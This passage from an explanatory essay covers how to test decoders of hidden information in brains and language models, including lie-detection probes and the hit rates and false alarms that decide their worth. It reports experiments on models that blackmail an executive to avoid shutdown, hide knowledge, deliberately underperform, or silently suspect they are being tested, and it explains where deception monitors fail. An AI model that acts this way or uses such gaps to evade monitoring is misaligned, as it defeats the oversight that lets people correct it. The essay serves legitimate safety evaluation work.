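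The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up facts and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had never learned them. The verbalizer still gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. It had learned a short list of possible answers and could have guessed from it, so Li and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Comparing targets is more informative. Averaged over the six attributes, this kind of verbalizer scored 0.24 when the target had learned the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't. Provided the two tests used comparable people, whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference to the score.

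Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from models with 8 billion parameters and mostly from question answering, although they report the same trends on a few other tasks. Larger verbalizers might read activations better, but they would also have more knowledge of their own to answer from. The researchers still consider the methods promising, and call for tests in which the target and the verbalizer would answer the same question differently.

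Using a verbalizer from another model family, in order to get one with different knowledge, has so far worked badly. When the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six sets of questions, while Llama reading its own activations scored between 0.41 and 0.84.

The test is cleaner if the researcher plants the secret herself. After training the verbalizer, she randomly assigns each model the word "gold" or "moon". She then gives every model the same request for a hint and reads the activations before the reply begins. The text up to that point is identical for every model, so even a perfect reconstruction of it would not reveal which word a model has. Any accuracy above chance must come from something else in the activations.

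### Replace the brain signal

Brain decoders now use language models too. The best known, the semantic decoder that Tang and colleagues published in 2023, produces running text from fMRI scans of someone listening to a story. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) describes the method. A language model proposes several continuations of the text, and a second model, trained on the person's earlier scans, predicts the brain activity each would produce. The decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best fits the real scan, then repeats the process for the next words.

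The decoder's output will read well whatever the scan contains, because a language model wrote it. It will also share common words with the actual story by chance. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the output with text that the same language model produced without guidance from the scans.

*Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) describes a test of this kind for a later decoder. The researchers ran the same search with random scores in place of the brain-based ones. Because length affects similarity scores, they first estimated the text's length from the scans so that the real and random versions would match. They ran the random search 200 times, and the p-value was the share of random texts that resembled the true text at least as closely as the decoder's text did. With 200 repetitions, the smallest p-value they could justify is 1 in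 201, or about 0.5%.

A decoder that passes such a test has used the scan, but perhaps only a little. *BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) fed fMRI signals directly into Llama 2 together with the preceding text, and had it predict the next few words that the person heard or read. As a control, it also gave the model scans from the wrong moments. On the dataset with the most data per person, the model assigned a higher probability to the true words with the right scan than with a wrong one 78.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the scans were useless. On two other datasets the figures were 64.9% and 66.5%. The scans therefore helped, but word overlap with the true text (a measure called BLEU-1) was 19.0% with the right scans and 16.7% with the wrong ones. People who compared the two outputs preferred the one from the right scan 48% of the time and the other 39% of the time.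 Most of the apparent quality came from the language model and the preceding text.

In other systems, the signal seems to contribute nothing. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, fed fMRI scans into a small Llama model along with a few of the preceding words. The model picked the correct next word from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time. When the researchers replaced every scan with zeros, it scored about 43%, even though they had blanked out half of the text during training to make it use the scans. They believe the scans still influenced the output and made it slightly worse, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion. The reported percentages would fit a test of only 35 words, which could easily miss a modest contribution from the scans.

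In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues examined systems that translate EEG recordings into the sentences people were reading. They trained one system on real recordings and another on random numbers, then tested each on both.

| Word overlap (BLEU-1), using the language model BART | With the true preceding words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
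| Trained on EEG, tested on noise | 39.3% | 13.9% |
| Trained on noise, tested on EEG | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Trained and tested on noise | 39.7% | 14.2% |

The middle column uses *teacher forcing*. At each step, the program gives the model the true previous words instead of the words the model has just produced. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test it supplies most of the answer. Without teacher forcing, the system given a recording of someone reading a lukewarm film review wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." T5, one of two other language models tried, did about one point better on EEG than on noise without teacher forcing, which is too little to be useful even if it is real. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several prominent systems still depend on teacher forcing in their tests.

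Training the decoder on noise, as well as testing it on noise, is the most valuable part of this design. A decoder trained on real recordings may do badly on noise because it has never seen anything like it. If its score drops, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. A decoder trained on noise has had the opportunity to learn how to score well without a signal.

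To show that decoded content comes from the brain, researchers must also replace the brain recording itself, not just what was extracted from it. The system in *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) extracts keywords from an EEG and then has a language model build a sentence around them. With random keywords, the sentences were still grammatical, but they matched the correct sentence much less often. This shows that the language model relies on the keywords. Replacing the EEG would test whether the keywords come from the brain.

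### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Image generators cause the same problem, and their results are more persuasive because people find it hard to disbelieve a realistic picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) reexamined two methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at by translating fMRI scans into instructions for an image generator. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, they shuffled the values of each voxel among the test pictures, so the scans no longer held any information about which picture the person had seen. When they then generated five images per scan and kept the one most similar to the true picture, as the study behind one of the methods had done, many of the results still looked convincing.

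This is partly the best-of-many problem, because the true picture is used to choose the winner. The limited variety of images also contributes. The dataset contains tens of thousands of scans per person, but its images fall into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same groups appear in training and testing. A generator that produces plausible pictures from those groups will sometimes produce one close to the true one.

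Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the translation step of the other method without the generator. They compared the features translated from each test scan with those of the true picture and all 8,859 training pictures. The true picture was almost never the closest match. In an easier test, the features only had to be closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Scores on this test were often above chance, even for groups of pictures that the researchers had left out of training and the translator could not identify. The researchers conclude that the methods mostly recognise a familiar category and the generator makes up the rest.

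The scans do contain visual detail. An older method from the same laboratory, which uses no text-guided generator, gave recognisable results on this dataset and on one designed to keep the training and test categories separate. The researchers have a stake in that comparison, but no method should produce good reconstructions from shuffled scans.

### What each control should show

| Control | If the decoder reads the secret | If the decoder supplies the answer |
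|---|---|---|
| No signal: zeros, or the question and text alone | Accuracy falls to the input-output baseline | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Noise, in training as well as testing | Accuracy falls to the input-output baseline | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Another target's signal | The answer changes to the other target's secret | The answer stays the same, or changes to something unrelated |
| A secret the decoder cannot know | Accuracy stays above chance | Accuracy falls to chance |
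| A fact that only the decoder knows | The decoder does no better than guessing | The decoder reports the fact |

Another target's signal is usually the most informative replacement. It looks like a normal signal, so the decoder is unlikely to fail because of unusual input, and researchers can predict how the answer should change. In the invented example with ten secret words, the decoder named the right word for 14 of 40 models. Suppose the researchers rerun it with each model's activations replaced by those of a model with a different word, and keep everything else the same. If the decoder reads the word from the activations, it should name the replacement's word about 14 times and the original word only about three times, by mistake. If it still names the original word 14 times, it is getting the answer from something the researchers didn't replace.

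## Test whether the system uses the decoded information

Replacing the activations given to a decoder shows whether the decoder's answer comes from them. To find out whether the target uses the same information, researchers have to change the activations inside the target, let it finish its computation and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model uses the decoded information. Their Jacobian lens links each word in the model's vocabulary to a direction in the activations. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, and gave it four kinds of task. When the passage was in Spanish, the lens showed the word "Spanish" in all four kinds of task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at every token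 of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was the same across eight passages. "Spanish" could have been decoded in any of the four tasks, but only the top two tasks depended on that information.

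The model needs information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it must get this from somewhere else. It may have used the passage, which the researchers had left unchanged. In a related experiment with eleven passages, they altered the activations at every position to change the represented line lengths from the forties to the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46, but when continuing the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. The lens showed no numbers while the model continued the text, so the model was evidently tracking length in a form that the lens doesn't read.

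### Predict, intervene, compare

The simplest intervention removes a piece of content. If $v$ is the direction for a word and $h$ is the activation, the researcher subtracts whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Removal gives a weak test, because almost any damage can stop a model from giving the right answer. Swapping one word for another gives a stronger test, because it predicts a particular wrong answer. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the amounts:

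$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

A full test has five steps:

1. Write down the answer that the edit should produce.
2. Make the edit and count how often that answer appears.
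3. Make equally large edits in other directions. In the example, if the two directions are perpendicular and one unit long, the edit has length $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2}$, or about 3.5, so the comparison edits should too.
4. Repeat the edit at layers and tokens where the decoder finds nothing.
5. Check tasks that shouldn't depend on the content.

Random directions are the usual comparison in step 3, but they are a weak one because an activation has thousands of dimensions and the model may barely respond to changes along most of them. A direction that carries other real content is a more demanding comparison.

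### From eight legs to six

The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

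They ran the same kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, picking each replacement at random from the same category. They also took single words, such as "France", and made the same swap in questions about the capital, the language and the continent.

| Swap | Number tested | Model gives the answer implied by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated middle step | 50 questions per model | 54% for Haiku 4.5, 70% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for Opus 4.5 |
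| One word across 16 kinds of question | 192 swaps | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

Swapping the middle step (here, the animal) took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer (the number) directly, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", and the swap worked only by adding some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

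Failed swaps are harder to interpret. They occurred mostly when the lens had detected little of the original word, and they were most common with number words. The model may not use the concepts in these swaps, or it may store them along directions that the lens identifies incorrectly.

In a further experiment, the researchers built a probe for each middle step, such as "China", without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that hint at that step and subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They then split the probe's direction into a part that a few lens words could account for and a remainder. The lens part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part alone changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder alone. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens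 part at its original value, the figure fell to 6%. So most of what a probe detects may have little direct effect on the answer.

They made a similar comparison, using edits of equal size, in a task where the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the lens part of the concept put the replacement among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The remainder is a stricter control than a random direction because it also carries information about the concept.

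### What suppression damages

The researchers tested the lens's words as a group by removing the ten most active ones at each token across a range of layers. They kept any word the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. The model still wrote fluently, and at most positions in ordinary text its next-word predictions changed far less than its answers to two-step questions did. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

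In tests on 14 tasks, performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translations, sonnets and analogies became worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

The damaged tasks also tend to be harder, and hard tasks may suffer more from any interference. The researchers helped address this by including random directions at the medium strength as a comparison, and by giving the model the same mathematics problems with and without written working. Written working made the model much more resistant to the suppression, as expected if the model otherwise has to hold the intermediate steps in its activations. However, enough suppression also disrupts fluent speech. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe their experience, removing more words or using later layers tended to make the replies incoherent,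 and Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before the content of its replies changed.

They also used suppression to test whether a model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers removed words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have had some effect, but in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Removing an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the change came from general damage to the activations.

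### How independent the support is

Anthropic studied its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. It invited the best-known outside reviews, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, the project's supervisor, and that the report was changing partly in response to their questions. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* quotes them calling the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". The cautions it reports, such as the model's lack of a body and of the brain's feedback loops, concern consciousness and don't affect whether the swaps work.

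This expert review is valuable, but it isn't replication. Earlier work by another group provides some separate support, since it redirected answers to multi-step questions by editing activations along directions from the older logit lens. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, so others can repeat the tests on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

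### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. In one run of a similar blackmail test, the model declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned being tested. A description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

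To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model judged whether each description indicated that Opus recognised a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The language model's judgments matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions.

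This rule gives the judge many chances to flag a transcript by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. The share of transcripts flagged therefore needs to be compared with the rate for ordinary use under the same rule.

| Transcripts | Descriptions indicate awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
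| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal programming sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

The figures for SWE-bench, the destructive-action tests and claude.ai come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In the destructive-action tests, the model never said that it suspected a test. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers chose the 5% threshold because the rate in the programming sessions was 4%, but that was only two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Results of 16% and 26% are therefore more convincing than one just above 5%.

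Even then, it isn't clear what the descriptions detected. One was counted as evidence of awareness, though it only described the text as consistent with SWE-bench's format. A model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it. Layout has produced misleading results in probes for evaluation awareness in the same way.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model expressed openly. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to where the model openly stated its suspicion didn't mention the suspicion.

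The researchers supported the measure with two further tests. In the first, they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, or subtracted it, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations. This test is partly circular because they changed every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the autoencoder may just have described what they had added. In the second, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness never rose, although several of the decreases were small enough to be noise. This test avoids the circularity, but an autoencoder that only recovered the style of the prompt would give the same result. The researchers treat the figures as relative, so 20% on this measure doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

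None of this tests whether the suspicion changed what Opus did. The researchers did test whether Opus used the decoded information in two smaller cases. They edited a description, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the poem changed to match about half the time, though some results were garbled. In the other case, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The edit didn't ask for odd numbers, so a simple push toward certain words can't explain the result. However, small details of the prompt altered Opus's behaviour in this setting, and the researchers could not reproduce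 the behaviour through the company's public service.

The strongest corroboration in the audit came from training data rather than activations. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions referred to that language long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

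Invented details remain a serious problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which further training hardly changed. Nobody knows how often the descriptions invent thoughts, because thoughts can't be checked against the text.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

An intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach on its own. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", most of the activation still comes from a sentence about spinning webs, and no ordinary sentence would produce that mixture. The model's response shows what it can do with the "ant" direction, which may differ from what it normally does. Researchers can reduce the chance of such a difference by using the smallest edit that works, checking that unrelated answers stay the same, and copying in activations recorded from a real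 sentence about ants.

Removal can also make information seem unused when the model normally uses it. If the model has a second copy of the information, or works it out again in a later layer, its behaviour won't change when researchers remove the first copy.

A successful swap also doesn't prove that the decoder chose the right words. If the direction labelled "spider" stood for "arachnid", the swap to "ant" could still change the model's answer from 8 to 6. It would help to test questions for which the two readings predict different answers, such as one about scorpions. The problem is worse for words that suggest a state of mind. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the lens often showed "damn". They tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but acknowledge that it could be a response to the instruction. Even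 if removing "damn" changed the model's behaviour, that wouldn't show that the model was annoyed.

### What remains possible in people

Researchers can't replace one thought with another in a person's brain. They can stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses or through electrodes implanted for medical reasons, but this affects many cells at once, and a change in behaviour may have nothing to do with the decoded content.

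People with blindsight have brain damage that leaves them unaware of objects in part of their visual field, yet they can guess where an object is more often than chance. Information can therefore guide a person's behaviour even when they can't report it. Brain injuries are limited evidence, though, because they differ from person to person and researchers can't assign them at random.

Researchers can randomly assign what people know. If only some volunteers learn which weapon the thief used, any systematic difference in their later behaviour comes from learning it. This shows that the knowledge affects behaviour, but not that the recorded signal is part of how it does so.

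Participants' mistakes can bring researchers a little closer to showing that the decoded information is used. Suppose a participant sees the arrows "up, right, up", the decoder reads their inner speech as "up, left, up", and they then answer "up, left, up". If the decoder regularly predicts such errors, its signal follows what the participant remembers instead of what was on the screen. The signal could still be a by-product of the memory, as a rise in skin conductance is, but a signal that follows memory may be enough for a police test.

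## Try new situations and count false alarms

Most of the decoders so far were tested on secrets that researchers had planted. Success on these tests is weak evidence that a decoder will find the unplanted secrets an auditor or a detective is looking for. Every "gold" model comes from the same recipe, so a decoder can succeed by detecting anything the recipe always produces. If it then fails on a real case, nobody notices, because nobody knows the right answer.

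In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways of getting a model to judge claims that people can't check. When their prompts asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The researchers call this a silent failure, and they could detect it only because they had the answers.

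### Change one thing at a time

A researcher can approach real cases in steps. If her decoder tells "gold" models from "moon" models, she can first reword the requests for hints, then change the topic of conversation, then try another kind of secret, such as a hidden goal, and finally move to a model she didn't use in developing the method. If the score drops at one step, she knows which change caused it. Changing everything at once is closer to real use, but she would learn very little about why the decoder failed.

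Cooney and colleagues found that their probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, but the two tests also involved different lies. To separate the effect of training from that of the new lies, they took one of the trained behaviours, hiding knowledge of the user's gender, and produced it with a prompt instead. One probe was still at chance (balanced accuracy 0.50), so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. Another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version and did worse on the trained one, so the training seems to be the problem for that probe.

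A probe's weights are usually useless on a different model, whose activations may have a different length. Testing a new model therefore means building a new probe by the same method, which may not work again. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies that a model had chosen to tell. They wrote the same denial of knowledge into a model's replies to easy questions and to questions nobody could answer, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.861 on a Llama model trained to hide the user's gender, but 0.440 on a Mistral model trained to do the same.

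### A probe that caught 96% of lies

Much of the later work tests a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe's input might include "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word was "largest" or "smallest". The probe, a linear classifier, learned to tell which instruction the model had received. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens.

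The researchers set the threshold by running the probe on replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, aiming to flag 1% of them. The probe was trained on simple facts, yet its AUC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. At that threshold, it caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

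Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code was supposed to set the threshold from each reply's average score, but it pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies. With the threshold set from the reply averages, the probe caught 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

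Even a correct threshold is valid only for replies like those in Alpaca. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. If 5% of conversations are fiction and the probe wrongly flags 20% of those, fiction alone causes false alarms in 1% of all conversations.

### Other kinds of lie

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, with lies told for several reasons. They used it to test a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes trained partly on direct fabrications, reading one early and one later layer. They also trained separate probes on examples of the kind of lie being tested. The table gives the AUCs.

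| What the model does | Instruction probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Fabrication probe, Mistral Small 24B (early / later layer) | Mistral, trained on the same kind of lie (early / later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| States a false fact when encouraged to lie | 0.95 | not tested | not tested |
| Lies about insider trading | 0.93 | not tested | not tested |
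| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Answers a hazardous question wrongly | 0.41 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.12 means the probe scores the honest reply higher 88% of the time. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this row but ruin the top three, so an auditor would have to know what kind of lie she was looking for to decide whether to reverse them.

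The last column suggests that the activations differ between lies and honest replies, and that the probes fail because they learned the wrong difference. But a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also use its confounds. In the bottom row, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues point out that flagging every denial gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

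They therefore compared lies and honest replies that both consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." An instruction probe at Llama's middle layer scored 0.936 on the whole dataset but only 0.779 on these replies. That is slightly above 0.733, the score exceeded by the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions. The lies and the honest replies also answered different questions, so the probe may have detected the topic.

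Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the wrong answers to hazardous questions, and its results conflicted with the answer key for 34% of Llama's supposed lies. If the key is wrong, the "lie" may be a sincere and correct answer.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original probe recipe on ten datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The AUC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 when the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for one set of lies told under pressure. They then trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

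They conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Picking the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they chose those probes by their test scores, so some of the gain is luck. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. Their advice is more useful to a company with a specific worry, such as a model that underperforms on purpose, than to an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding.

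Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models, detectors of prompted lies tended to work better on more capable models. Al Zami and colleagues scored an instruction probe on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. It would have placed fifth of 30, but the leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

### Good rankings, few detections

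A monitor can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at its threshold. The middle-layer probe had an AUC of 0.936 on denials about hazardous questions because it usually scored the lies above honest replies to the same kind of question. But the Alpaca threshold was set from ordinary conversation, and all 139 lies scored below it.

Averaged over five kinds of lie, that probe caught 28% of lies and flagged 3% of honest replies. The knowledge direction caught 34% of lies and flagged 23% of honest replies. Both thresholds were meant to produce 1% false alarms, so the false-alarm rate needs testing in new situations as much as the hit rate does. When Al Zami and colleagues reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, their best detector caught only 47% of the lies.

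### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases contain a real secret. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate correctly flags 90 of them, and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases contain a secret, $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

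The last row of the table uses the instruction probe's average on the five kinds of lie.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 28% | 3% | 28 | 297 | 9% |

If one case in 10,000 contains a secret, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate is right in just 8% of the cases it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also lowers the hit rate, so a real detector may not be able to achieve the rates in the third row.

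It takes many cases to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would get through $n$ cases without a false alarm with probability $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 2{,}995$. A researcher therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a secret, and no false alarms among them, to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. With one false alarm, she needs more than 4,700 cases. If she tests 10,000 cases and finds ten false alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

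Al Zami and colleagues used 2,000 Alpaca replies to set their thresholds. A 1% threshold depends on the 20 highest scores, but a 0.1% threshold would depend on two. The cases also have to be independent and resemble those the detector will be used on. Three thousand replies to variations of one prompt are not enough, and neither are 3,000 ordinary requests if the detector will also be applied to fiction.

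### A brain scan in court

Lorne Semrau ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of health-care fraud. ABA Journal's *In Case of First Impression, 6th Circuit Nixes Lie-Detecting MRI* reports that he offered a functional MRI scan at his trial to show that he was generally truthful when he said he had billed in good faith. The expert, Steven Laken, had patented his own version of the test. Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau* reports that Laken put its accuracy at 86% to 97%, based on laboratory studies.

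A laboratory figure is more convincing if the researchers fix their scoring rule on one group of volunteers and test it on another. But if the second group does the same task, only the people have changed. Semrau was answering questions about his own past conduct while facing a possible conviction, so the topic, the kind of possible lie and the person were all new at once.

The trial court excluded the scan, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed in September 2012. The appeals court relied on two rules of evidence, one requiring expert methods to be reliable and the other allowing judges to exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to help it. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Semrau*, the central problem was the lack of established error rates in real-world settings. The trial court had also found no developed standards for using the method in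 real cases and, according to *the new lie detector test* (2012), considered the error rate too high even in the research that supported the method.

*More on Semrau* (2012) welcomes the appeals court's recognition that two numbers are needed to describe a test's errors. When a defendant offers his own scan, the more important number is how often the test clears liars. The same article calls the testing "unilateral". A defence team that arranges its own scans can choose which results to offer. If a test clears 14% of liars, and a liar can take it twice and discard a bad result, his chance of getting a favourable scan rises to 26%, assuming errors on the two scans are independent.

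A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused to admit similar evidence in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept the method, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection* by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. The Sixth Circuit allowed that evidence from a more advanced technology might one day be admissible, in a passage that Day on Torts quotes in *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging To Prove that A Witness is Not Lying*.

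### The evidence each use requires

A detector whose flags are wrong 85% of the time can still be useful as a source of leads. An investigator who would otherwise have to check 10,000 cases can check 585 and find 90 of the 100 secrets. The detector must beat chance on kinds of secret it wasn't trained on, and its flags must be easy to check by other means. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors and consider it plausible. They note that such a detector could help even if it responded to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying.

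For routine monitoring, an operator needs hit rates for the kinds of deception they most want to catch and a false-alarm rate measured on their own traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 1,000 false flags daily, which someone has to read. The operator should measure both rates again whenever the model changes.

An accusation needs far more evidence. Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims about a model's beliefs with, for example, 95% confidence, but they think this is well out of reach. Suppose one suspect in 100 is guilty. For a flagged suspect to be 95% likely to be guilty, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.05%, even if the detector catches every guilty suspect. Showing this would take more than 5,600 innocent cases without a false alarm. If the accused is a language model and the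 claim is about models in general, each case should be a different model, but Al Zami and colleagues' main comparison covers four models.

A detector can have a higher false-alarm rate when other evidence already points to guilt. If that evidence makes guilt as likely as not, a positive result from a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 4.7% false-alarm rate raises the probability of guilt to 95%, provided the detector's errors are unrelated to the other evidence. The Concealed Information Test can come close to 95% without being tried on thousands of innocent people, because its false-alarm rate can be calculated from the questions. In the earlier example with six questions, an informed person reacts most strongly to the right item on all six questions in 12% of tests, and an uninformed person does so in 0.006%. That result would raise the probability that a suspect has the knowledge from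 1% to about 95%, as long as no details had leaked and the wrong answers were equally plausible.

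## Judge a published claim: activation oracles

One paper rarely contains every comparison needed to test its claim, so judging the claim usually means also reading later work by other people. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They make a good example because several groups tested them within a year. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues claimed that an oracle can recover secrets the other model never states.

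### The original results

They tested the oracles on four tasks. Three used the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. For the fourth, they trained six models of their own to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and a language model acting as auditor had to work out what the training had changed.

| Task | Oracle | Best other method that reads activations | Oracle against the best text-only method |
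|---|---|---|---|
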